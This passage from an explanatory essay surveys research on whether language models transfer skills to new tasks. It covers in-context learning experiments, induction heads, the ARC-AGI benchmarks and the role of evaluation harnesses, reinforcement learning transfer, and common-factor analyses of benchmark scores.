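The transformer could not have done this by recalling a similar function from training. It was trained on 32 million functions, but even the closest would have given an average error of about 0.2. When the researchers trained it on only 10,000 functions, the closest match would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the transformer did almost as well as before. The researchers also trained transformers to learn more complicated functions from prompts, including decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests.

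Whether this counts as learning a new task depends on how tasks are divided. Each function was new, but the method for finding it was always the same, and the transformer had practised that method in every training prompt, so one could reasonably call all of it a single task, linear regression. The experiment shows that a transformer can acquire a learning procedure and run it without changing its weights. Whether GPT-3 acquired one from web text remains open, since nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples.

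### How many tasks a model must see

Garg and colleagues mostly trained their transformer on an unlimited number of new functions, but real training data contains a limited range of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) therefore asked how many functions a transformer must be trained on before it can learn new ones.

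The researchers chose a fixed number of linear functions, $M$, and built each training prompt from one of them. The inputs had 8 numbers, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the outputs contained random noise. In the main experiment they trained the transformer on 128 million prompts whatever the value of $M$, so a larger $M$ meant more variety but fewer prompts per function. They then tested it on functions from the training list and on new ones.

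They compared its answers with those of two statistical methods. The first assumes that the function must be one of the $M$ on the training list:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{known}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} e^{-S_l/2\sigma^2}} \; w^{(i)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j} \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2$$

The second, ridge regression, allows any weights at all but treats small ones as more likely:

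$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

- $\hat{w}$ is the method's estimate of the function's weights.
- $w^{(i)}$ is the list of weights of the $i$-th training function.
- $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the input and output of the $j$-th example in the prompt. $X$ and $y$ collect all of them.
- $S_i$ measures how badly the $i$-th training function fits the examples. The worse the fit, the less that function contributes to the estimate.
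- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The difference is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the training list contains only the functions with weights 1 and 3, and the prompt comes from a new function with weight 2.5. The examples contain no noise, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Examples in the prompt | Known-function estimate | Ridge estimate |
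|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2.5 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| also 2 → 5 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| also 3 → 7.5 | 3.00 | 2.46 |

The known-function method settles on 3, the nearest weight on its list, and further examples only increase the probability it assigns to this wrong answer. Ridge regression starts further away but approaches 2.5 as examples are added. The known-function method corresponds to the account of Xie and colleagues, in which examples select something the model has already learned. This method also gives the lowest possible error on the training functions, so training pushes the transformer towards it.

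With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the known-function method, doing very well on those functions and badly on new ones. It did better on new functions as the number of training functions grew, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on more prompts without adding any functions, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below the threshold, the extra training eventually moved the transformer towards the known-function method. Above it, the extra training moved the transformer towards ridge regression, even though the prompts still came from the same limited list of functions. The transformer became better at functions outside the list but did not reach the lowest possible error on those it was trained on.

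The researchers checked whether the transformer had not trained long enough to memorise a long list. They trained a smaller one for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. The threshold grew slowly as the problem became harder, from about 16,000 functions for inputs of 8 numbers to about 65,000 for inputs of 32, although the range of possible functions grows exponentially with the length of the input. Giving the small transformer more layers raised its threshold, perhaps because it could then memorise more.

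If language models behave the same way, the large number of tasks in their training data could enable them to learn tasks that are missing from it. More text of the same kind would not be enough, since below the threshold extra practice made the transformer worse at new functions. But Raventós and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so we can't tell from this experiment which side of a threshold GPT-3 was on. The new tasks were also all of one type, as in Garg and colleagues' experiment.

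### Later work on the threshold

Several later studies confirmed that variety matters and examined what kind of variety is needed. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in every setting it studied, including one about drawing balls from urns. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the threshold remains when the training tasks share a structure instead of being spread evenly in all directions, and its position does not depend on which tasks the model is later tested on.

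The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions. Each function's weights can be pictured as an arrow, and the researchers used only arrows within a certain angle of a chosen direction, then varied that angle. Once it reached about 120 degrees, the transformers could also learn functions whose arrows pointed outside the training region. The threshold was about the same whatever the number of layers.

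Researchers have begun to study these effects theoretically. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a small number of independent tasks is enough to pretrain a very simple one-layer model. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that variety lets a model handle tasks from regions that had zero probability in the training data. This contradicts the strictest form of the recognition view. Variety can also speed up training, because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences more quickly. Experiments with GPT-2-type transformers agreed with both results.

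### Induction heads

These experiments don't show what happens inside a language model when it uses an example. The best-known explanation is the induction head, a mechanism that continues patterns that have already appeared in the prompt. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together to do this.

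Take the text "Dana Okoro paid and Dana", and suppose that each word is one token. The likely continuation is "Okoro", which the model can find in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The model's representation of "Okoro" now includes the fact that "Dana" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Dana", the induction head, in a later layer, gives the most weight to any earlier token that followed a "Dana". That token is "Okoro".
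3. The induction head copies this token forward, which raises the probability of "Okoro" as the next word.

*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, calls the two operations prefix matching and copying. They work even if the name Dana Okoro never appeared in training, because the match is between two parts of the prompt. An induction head is therefore a simple case of learning from context, although the model learned the general operation in pretraining.

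Few-shot prompts usually require more than literal repetition, since the last question differs from the examples. The 2022 paper argues that induction heads also play a major part in this broader in-context learning, including in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports part of this claim with a direct test. The researchers switched off all the induction heads in three language models and asked the models to predict artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

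The result for the largest of the three suggests that bigger models may have additional ways to use a prompt. Predicting ordinary text also takes more than copying whatever followed a word the last time it appeared. In an article about American cities, "New" may be followed by "York" in one sentence and "Orleans" in the next, so the heads have to use more of the context. Induction heads also take longer to appear when the training sequences are longer, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

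### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Researchers can also look for transfer in trained language models by changing a rule of a familiar task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including two-digit addition in bases other than ten. In base nine there is no digit 9, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The sum 45 + 36 is 81 in base ten but 82 in base nine. Adapting to the new base requires understanding how carrying works, and having memorised base-ten sums is not enough.

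The table shows the percentage of additions GPT-4 got right when the researchers asked it to work step by step. To test whether it had understood the instruction, they first checked that it could name the next number in each base. In the last column, the prompt also contained 16 worked examples.

| Base | Naming the next number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
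| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

Other changes had similar effects. GPT-4 correctly predicted what a short Python program would output 73.5% of the time, but when told that lists were numbered from one instead of zero, its accuracy fell to 24.8%. Its accuracy in judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped places, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy fell less on logic problems, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

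The three other models in the study, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, also usually did worse on the altered tasks. Models tended to do better when the altered version was fairly common. For example, GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that a good part of its skill came from practice. But most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that were better at the ordinary version were usually better at the altered one too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

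The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the altered tasks may be harder in themselves. Base eleven has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base nine are slightly longer on average. People would also slow down in an unfamiliar base, although Wu and colleagues expected them to succeed with enough time. The comparison could also err in the other direction. The web contains some arithmetic in base nine, so the models might have done even worse on a rule absent from their training data.

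These scores are from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4's improvement in base nine, from 38.6% to 88.4%, is the most informative result on the older question of whether models learn new tasks or recognise old ones, because its weights did not change. The worked examples may have taught it how to carry in base nine, or they may have prompted it to apply a method it had already learned. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need tasks that a model cannot have practised, which is the idea behind the ARC-AGI puzzles.

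## 2019 to 2026: Tests built from problems the system cannot have seen

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a test made of puzzles that each follow their own rule. He kept some of the puzzles secret so that neither a system nor its developers could practise on them. He argued that AI research needed such a test because a high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence.

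### Skill bought with training data

Chollet's reason was that developers can raise a program's skill at one task without making it better at others, either by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by adding training data. He imagined a program with a table that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, the program would find the most similar stored one and copy the response. With enough entries it could play the game well, but it would be useless at anything else.

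OpenAI's Dota 2 system trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, yet it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who were not champions to find reliable ways to beat it.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well had to learn it, and the abilities they used to learn it are useful for many other tasks. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine.

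Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much it practised, and how far the new situations differ from those it practised. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise equally on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula does not adjust for these factors, so an agent's built-in knowledge counts fully towards its score.

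Chollet did not think human intelligence was universal. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest remaining point each time. He therefore limited his test to problems that people can solve using knowledge they are probably born with. This knowledge includes basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no language or learned symbols.

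### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Here is a miniature puzzle in which numbers represent colours:

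```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
2 0 0    0 0 2      0 0 3    3 0 0      4 4 0    ? ? ?
2 2 0 →  0 2 2      0 3 0 →  0 3 0      0 0 5 →  ? ? ?
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the answer is 0 4 4 above 5 0 0. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and harder rules. In one, a diagonal line continues until it hits a red obstacle, then bounces off. The solver must get every square right and originally had three attempts.

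The puzzles are laid out like few-shot prompts, but each of the 1,000 has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 private. In 2019, he knew of no machine learning method that could solve them. He acknowledged that nobody had shown that success on the puzzles predicted success at other tasks, and that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two more versions. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three.

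| Version | Released | What the solver faces | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | A grid puzzle with a few solved examples | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same format, but with rules that take several steps or depend on one another | 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | A game of several levels with no stated rules or goal | 8 minutes, for those who finish |

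In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation made 135 games and keeps 110 of them hidden. It deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different from them.

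To decide whether two games were different tasks, the designers checked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The check ensures that the rules of one game are little help with another, although all the games share the same grid, controls and division into levels.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and a game qualified if at least two finished it on their first attempt, so a typical person might not finish them all.

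The score depends on how few actions a system needs, which prevents it from succeeding by trying everything. For each level, it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

- $S$ is the score for the level, which is zero if the system does not complete it.
- $h$ is the number of actions taken by a roughly median player among the people who completed the level.
- $a$ is the number of actions the system took.

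A system that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A system that completes every level with 26% more actions than the human scores about 63%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed to complete levels or that it used too many actions to complete them.

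### How the scores rose

For several years, making language models larger barely improved scores on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that people had written by hand. In 2024 the best competition score rose to 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples in a puzzle before the model answers. Late that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, made a breakthrough on the same puzzles. Language models that answer without such steps still did poorly in March 2026. The kind of in-context learning that GPT-3 displayed was evidently not enough for rules this unfamiliar.

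ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for less than two years. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition score on its hidden puzzles in 2025 was 24%. By December of that year, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by combining OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its own software, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams had passed 85% on the hidden puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

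Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles, which Chollet argued can raise scores without improving a system's ability to generalise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden ones in the test will differ much from those the model has trained on. The foundation believes this has happened to both grid versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the test uses for those numbers.

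A small model in the 2026 competition also suggests that specialised training can achieve a lot. It had 76 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2, and its developers trained it from scratch, yet it scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand.

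*PotARCin* (2026) raises a further doubt about ARC-AGI-1, where the leading models now solve nearly every problem. A solver that produces the right grid once may not have learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems.

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to make such preparation harder, and at first the best models scored almost nothing. In spring 2026 the foundation examined 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. It traced their scores of less than 1% to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows them in per cent for two ways of running the models.

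| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 96% figure fits only the 99.9% result, because a system that efficient on nearly every level would score far above 62.7%. The model described how each unfamiliar game worked as a set of logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves.

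### What the harness changes

A harness is the software around a model that supplies memory, tools and the loop in which the model acts. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs. In a game with hundreds of moves, the harness therefore determines what information from earlier moves the model can use.

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 and found two causes in the official harness, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.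 One screen has 4,096 squares, so if each square takes at least one character, the model could see no more than about 40 past screens, while a single level can take a person 50 moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

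OpenAI concluded that the official test had withheld the model's memory. The complaint is reasonable, because the people in the foundation's test centre did not forget their plans after every key press, and neither of OpenAI's two changes contains information about the games. The results for GPT-6 Astra support this explanation because they come from hidden games. With the standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored 98.4% at medium effort, and further effort made almost no difference. Much of the extra effort with the standard harness seems to have gone into repeating reasoning the model had already done.

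Other harnesses add more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one that requires a model to write a game's rules as a computer program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. The higher score is somewhat inflated because the researchers took games in which the model had scored below 80%, replayed them at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. But most of the gain came from a method that people had devised and the model had not adopted unprompted.

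The foundation objects to such harnesses because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'. As an extreme example, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

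The Duke harness is hard to classify, however. It mainly lets the model search its past observations with code, which is a form of memory. If Opus 4.6 had lacked only memory, the harness should have helped in both games. A harness can also be general itself. NVIDIA (2026) built an agent system to speed up programs that run on its chips. When it connected the system to ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5's score on the public games rose from 30% to 100%.

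The strongest competition entries combined many techniques. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using an open model without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out. Frieder attributes the result to many such design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

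Both explanations are therefore right, but about different harnesses. When a harness only preserves a model's own reasoning, the result is due to the model. A harness that tells the model to write and test a program of the game supplies part of the method, even if the same method would work in many other settings. The best check is whether the harness still helps with games its designers have never seen. The harness that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning did, but results from the public games alone cannot show whether the others would.

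For someone assessing danger, the size of the gain matters more than whether the model or the harness deserves credit for it. Anyone who can use a model can build a harness for it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored both 13% and 95% with the same weights. A developer who tested it only with the official harness would have badly underestimated what users could get it to do.

### Open mathematical problems

Puzzle designers have to invent new problems and keep them secret, but mathematicians already have many problems with no known answer. Even a model trained on every published paper about one of these problems cannot have copied the solution, unless an overlooked paper already contained it.

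OpenAI's October 2026 release, described earlier, is the largest test of this kind. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI mostly used single prompts, which matters for the dispute about harnesses because it left people little room to guide the model towards each solution.

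The results rule out copied answers, but they do not show how far the model had to go beyond what it had learned. Some of the 4,000 open problems will be open mainly because few people have worked on them, and a known technique may be enough to solve them. The model may have succeeded mostly on those. This explanation does not work for the most famous problems. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that experts had been trying to prove since 1859.

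Mathematics is also unusually well suited to current training methods. In its March 2026 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and its answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. The foundation concluded that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", except that they now train on chains of reasoning instead of just answers.

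### A new problem or a new kind of task

A system can handle one of these forms of novelty well and the other poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s, but it scored 7.8% on games that members of the public finish in minutes. The conjecture states that if a network of points joined by lines stays connected when any single line is removed, one can choose a set of closed loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

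The model had trained on proving theorems, so its new proof was a case of generalising to a new example of a familiar task, though an extraordinarily hard one. A conjecture states exactly what has to be proved, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the goal of the game. By Chollet's measure, even superhuman skill at proofs is weak evidence of intelligence if it took an enormous amount of mathematical training to produce.

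The harness explains part of the contrast, because it discarded the model's reasoning between moves. But after OpenAI fixed this, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. It could solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, yet it was not good at simple games of an unfamiliar kind. This is evidence against a strong form of the generality premise, that a system brilliant at one hard task can be expected to do well at easier tasks in other areas.

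The contrast ended within five weeks of OpenAI publishing its explanation, when GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score on the hidden games. Faisal reports that the foundation now attributes such scores and the recent proofs to the same set of abilities: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

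GPT-6 Astra's score is strong evidence of transfer if it improved at the games because it became better at reasoning in general. But OpenAI could also have trained it on many similar games, as developers probably did with the earlier grid puzzles. Hiding the test games keeps a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on similar ones.

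## 2024 to 2026: Does breadth come from transfer or from training on everything?

Since 2024, developers have trained models directly on a growing range of tasks. As with GPT-6 Astra and games, it is therefore unclear whether most of what current models can do comes from transfer or from practice on similar tasks.

They do this with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Suppose a developer gives a pretrained model a programming problem and keeps a set of tests that any correct program will pass. The model attempts the problem eight times, writing out its reasoning and then a program, and two of the programs pass. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of those two attempts more probable and that of the six failures less probable. After a very large number of problems, the model more often reasons in ways that lead to correct answers. Nobody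 has to write solutions for the model to imitate, so the amount of training material is limited mainly by how many problems the developer can find and check.

Companies started with mathematics and programming because answers in those fields are easy to check. Once a company has built the equipment for one field, it can add another. This brings back Ngo's task-based approach in a new form, with one model trained on every task instead of a separate system for each. A model that is good at mathematics, programming and law may have transferred skills between them, or it may have been trained on each one separately.

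The source of a model's breadth affects what its developer can control. A company knows which tasks it used in reinforcement learning, but nobody knows every task that web text contains. If the breadth comes mainly from the reinforcement learning tasks, the company can predict most of the model's strengths from its training records and can limit its ability in a dangerous field by leaving that field out. If skills transfer readily, leaving the field out gives much less protection.

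### Training in one field and testing in others

The most direct way to look for transfer is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on others. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer to closely related tasks by changing the rules of a task after training. It used an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers.

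One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets. In training the model answered with compass directions, such as "north", and in the test it had to use relative ones, such as "left". Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table shows percentage accuracy under the changed rules.

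| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In all four cases, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule and imitation reduced it. The collapse to 1.3% suggests that the model trained by imitation had learned to give compass directions regardless of the prompt's instructions. Still, the game is nearly the same whether a king is worth 10 or 13, and reinforcement learning's gains there were only about three percentage points.

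In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

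Other experiments found that even reinforcement learning transfers unevenly. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained models on single fields and reported large gains on similar tasks. Gains in other fields were inconsistent and could vanish where the new field required a different pattern of reasoning. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on how common a field is in pretraining text. Using 92,000 checkable problems in six fields, they found that models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in that text, when trained on other fields, but improved substantially at the rarer logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on them directly.

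This pattern makes sense if reinforcement learning in one field often teaches a model to make better use of what it learned about another in pretraining. A model pretrained on many science textbooks may get better at science when training on mathematics teaches it to work through problems at length and check its steps. Those habits are less useful in a field that pretraining hardly covered. If so, transfer is real but depends on whether pretraining covered the new field.

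These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones and at most a few kinds of training task, so they may underestimate transfer in the largest companies' models. Raventós and colleagues found that their small transformer learned to handle new functions only after training on enough different ones. If something similar holds for reinforcement learning, training on very many tasks could itself produce transfer, and both explanations could be right. Outsiders cannot check this because the companies do not publish full lists of their training tasks.

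### What a common factor is

Researchers without access to training records have looked for signs of general ability in models' published test scores. Psychologists have looked for it in human test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The table shows made-up scores for four models.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Law | Average |
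|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | 27 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 67 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 | 73 |

The columns rise together, though not perfectly. The correlation is 0.8 between programming and each of the other two subjects, and 0.6 between mathematics and law, where 1 would mean that the scores move exactly in step and 0 that they are unrelated. The simplest version of the method, principal component analysis, replaces the three scores with one combined score that preserves as much of the difference between the models as possible:

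$$g = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{K}$$

- $g$ is a model's combined score, often called the general or common factor.
- $K$ is the number of tests, here three.
- $z_k$ is the model's score on test $k$ after rescaling, so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
- $w_k$ is the weight of test $k$. The squares of the weights add up to 1.
- $\lambda_1$ is the variance of $g$ when the weights are chosen to make that variance as large as possible.

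If the three tests were uncorrelated, $\lambda_1$ would be 1 and the factor would account for a third of the variance. If they were perfectly correlated, $\lambda_1$ would be 3 and the factor would account for all of it. Here $\lambda_1$ is 2.47, so the factor accounts for 82%. The best weights are 0.61 for programming and 0.56 for each of the other two tests, so $g$ is close to a plain average. The remaining 18% of the variance consists of differences in which subjects each model is better or worse at. For example, model C is better at law than at the other two subjects, and model D is worse at it.

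Real scores look much like this. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. They used factor analysis, which separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. Two other studies used principal component analysis, which does not. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that one component accounted for 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks and 96 public leaderboard entries, some of which were the same model at different settings. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a figure of 90% for 19 models on 5 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, the corresponding share in people is typically 40 to 60%.

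The factor also extends beyond exam questions. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Scores on these four correlated with scores on the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and a model's average on the other eleven tests predicted 77% of the variance in scores on the four.

### The same table without any transfer

Suppose that nothing a model learns about programming helps it with mathematics or law, and that a different company builds each of the four models in the table. Company D can afford the most practice material in every subject, and company A the least. The scores come out as before, and so does the factor of 82%. We would therefore expect a strong common factor whether abilities transfer between subjects or larger models are simply trained on more of everything.

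There is evidence that model size and date produce part of the correlation between tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied models on a leaderboard for open systems and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to stand in for model size. Zhu reports that when Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

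The leading companies seldom publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Newer models are usually built with more computing power, better data and more fine-tuning. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the common factor. Removing the time trend from every test lowered the first factor's share of the tests' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no drop. In Krakauer's smaller sample, a similar adjustment lowered the factor's share of total variance from 90% to 77%.

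A substantial factor remains after these adjustments, but it need not come from transfer either. Two companies that release models in the same month can still have very different budgets, and the richer one may train its model more heavily in every field. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need models of equal size and age trained on different fields, and leaderboards contain few such sets of models.

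The factor is still useful for assessing danger. Whatever causes it, a model that is well ahead in mathematics and programming will probably be ahead in other fields too, including harmful ones that its assessors have not tested. The factor is also evidence against the idea that developers must weaken a model in one field to strengthen it in another, since such a trade-off would make correlations between tests negative.

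### Uneven profiles

Models from different companies have recognisable strengths. If skills transferred perfectly, it would make little difference which field a company concentrated on. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and a model should score 50% when the two are equal. This worked well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, but there were exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues considered this weak evidence that the two companies had optimised for different things.

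Puzzles with images show a wider gap. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on finding the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. The best models matched or beat people when the patterns were text. When the patterns were pictures, a model's score barely correlated with its average on ordinary benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09), though it did predict scores on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. The sample is small, and all ten models predate GPT-6 Astra.

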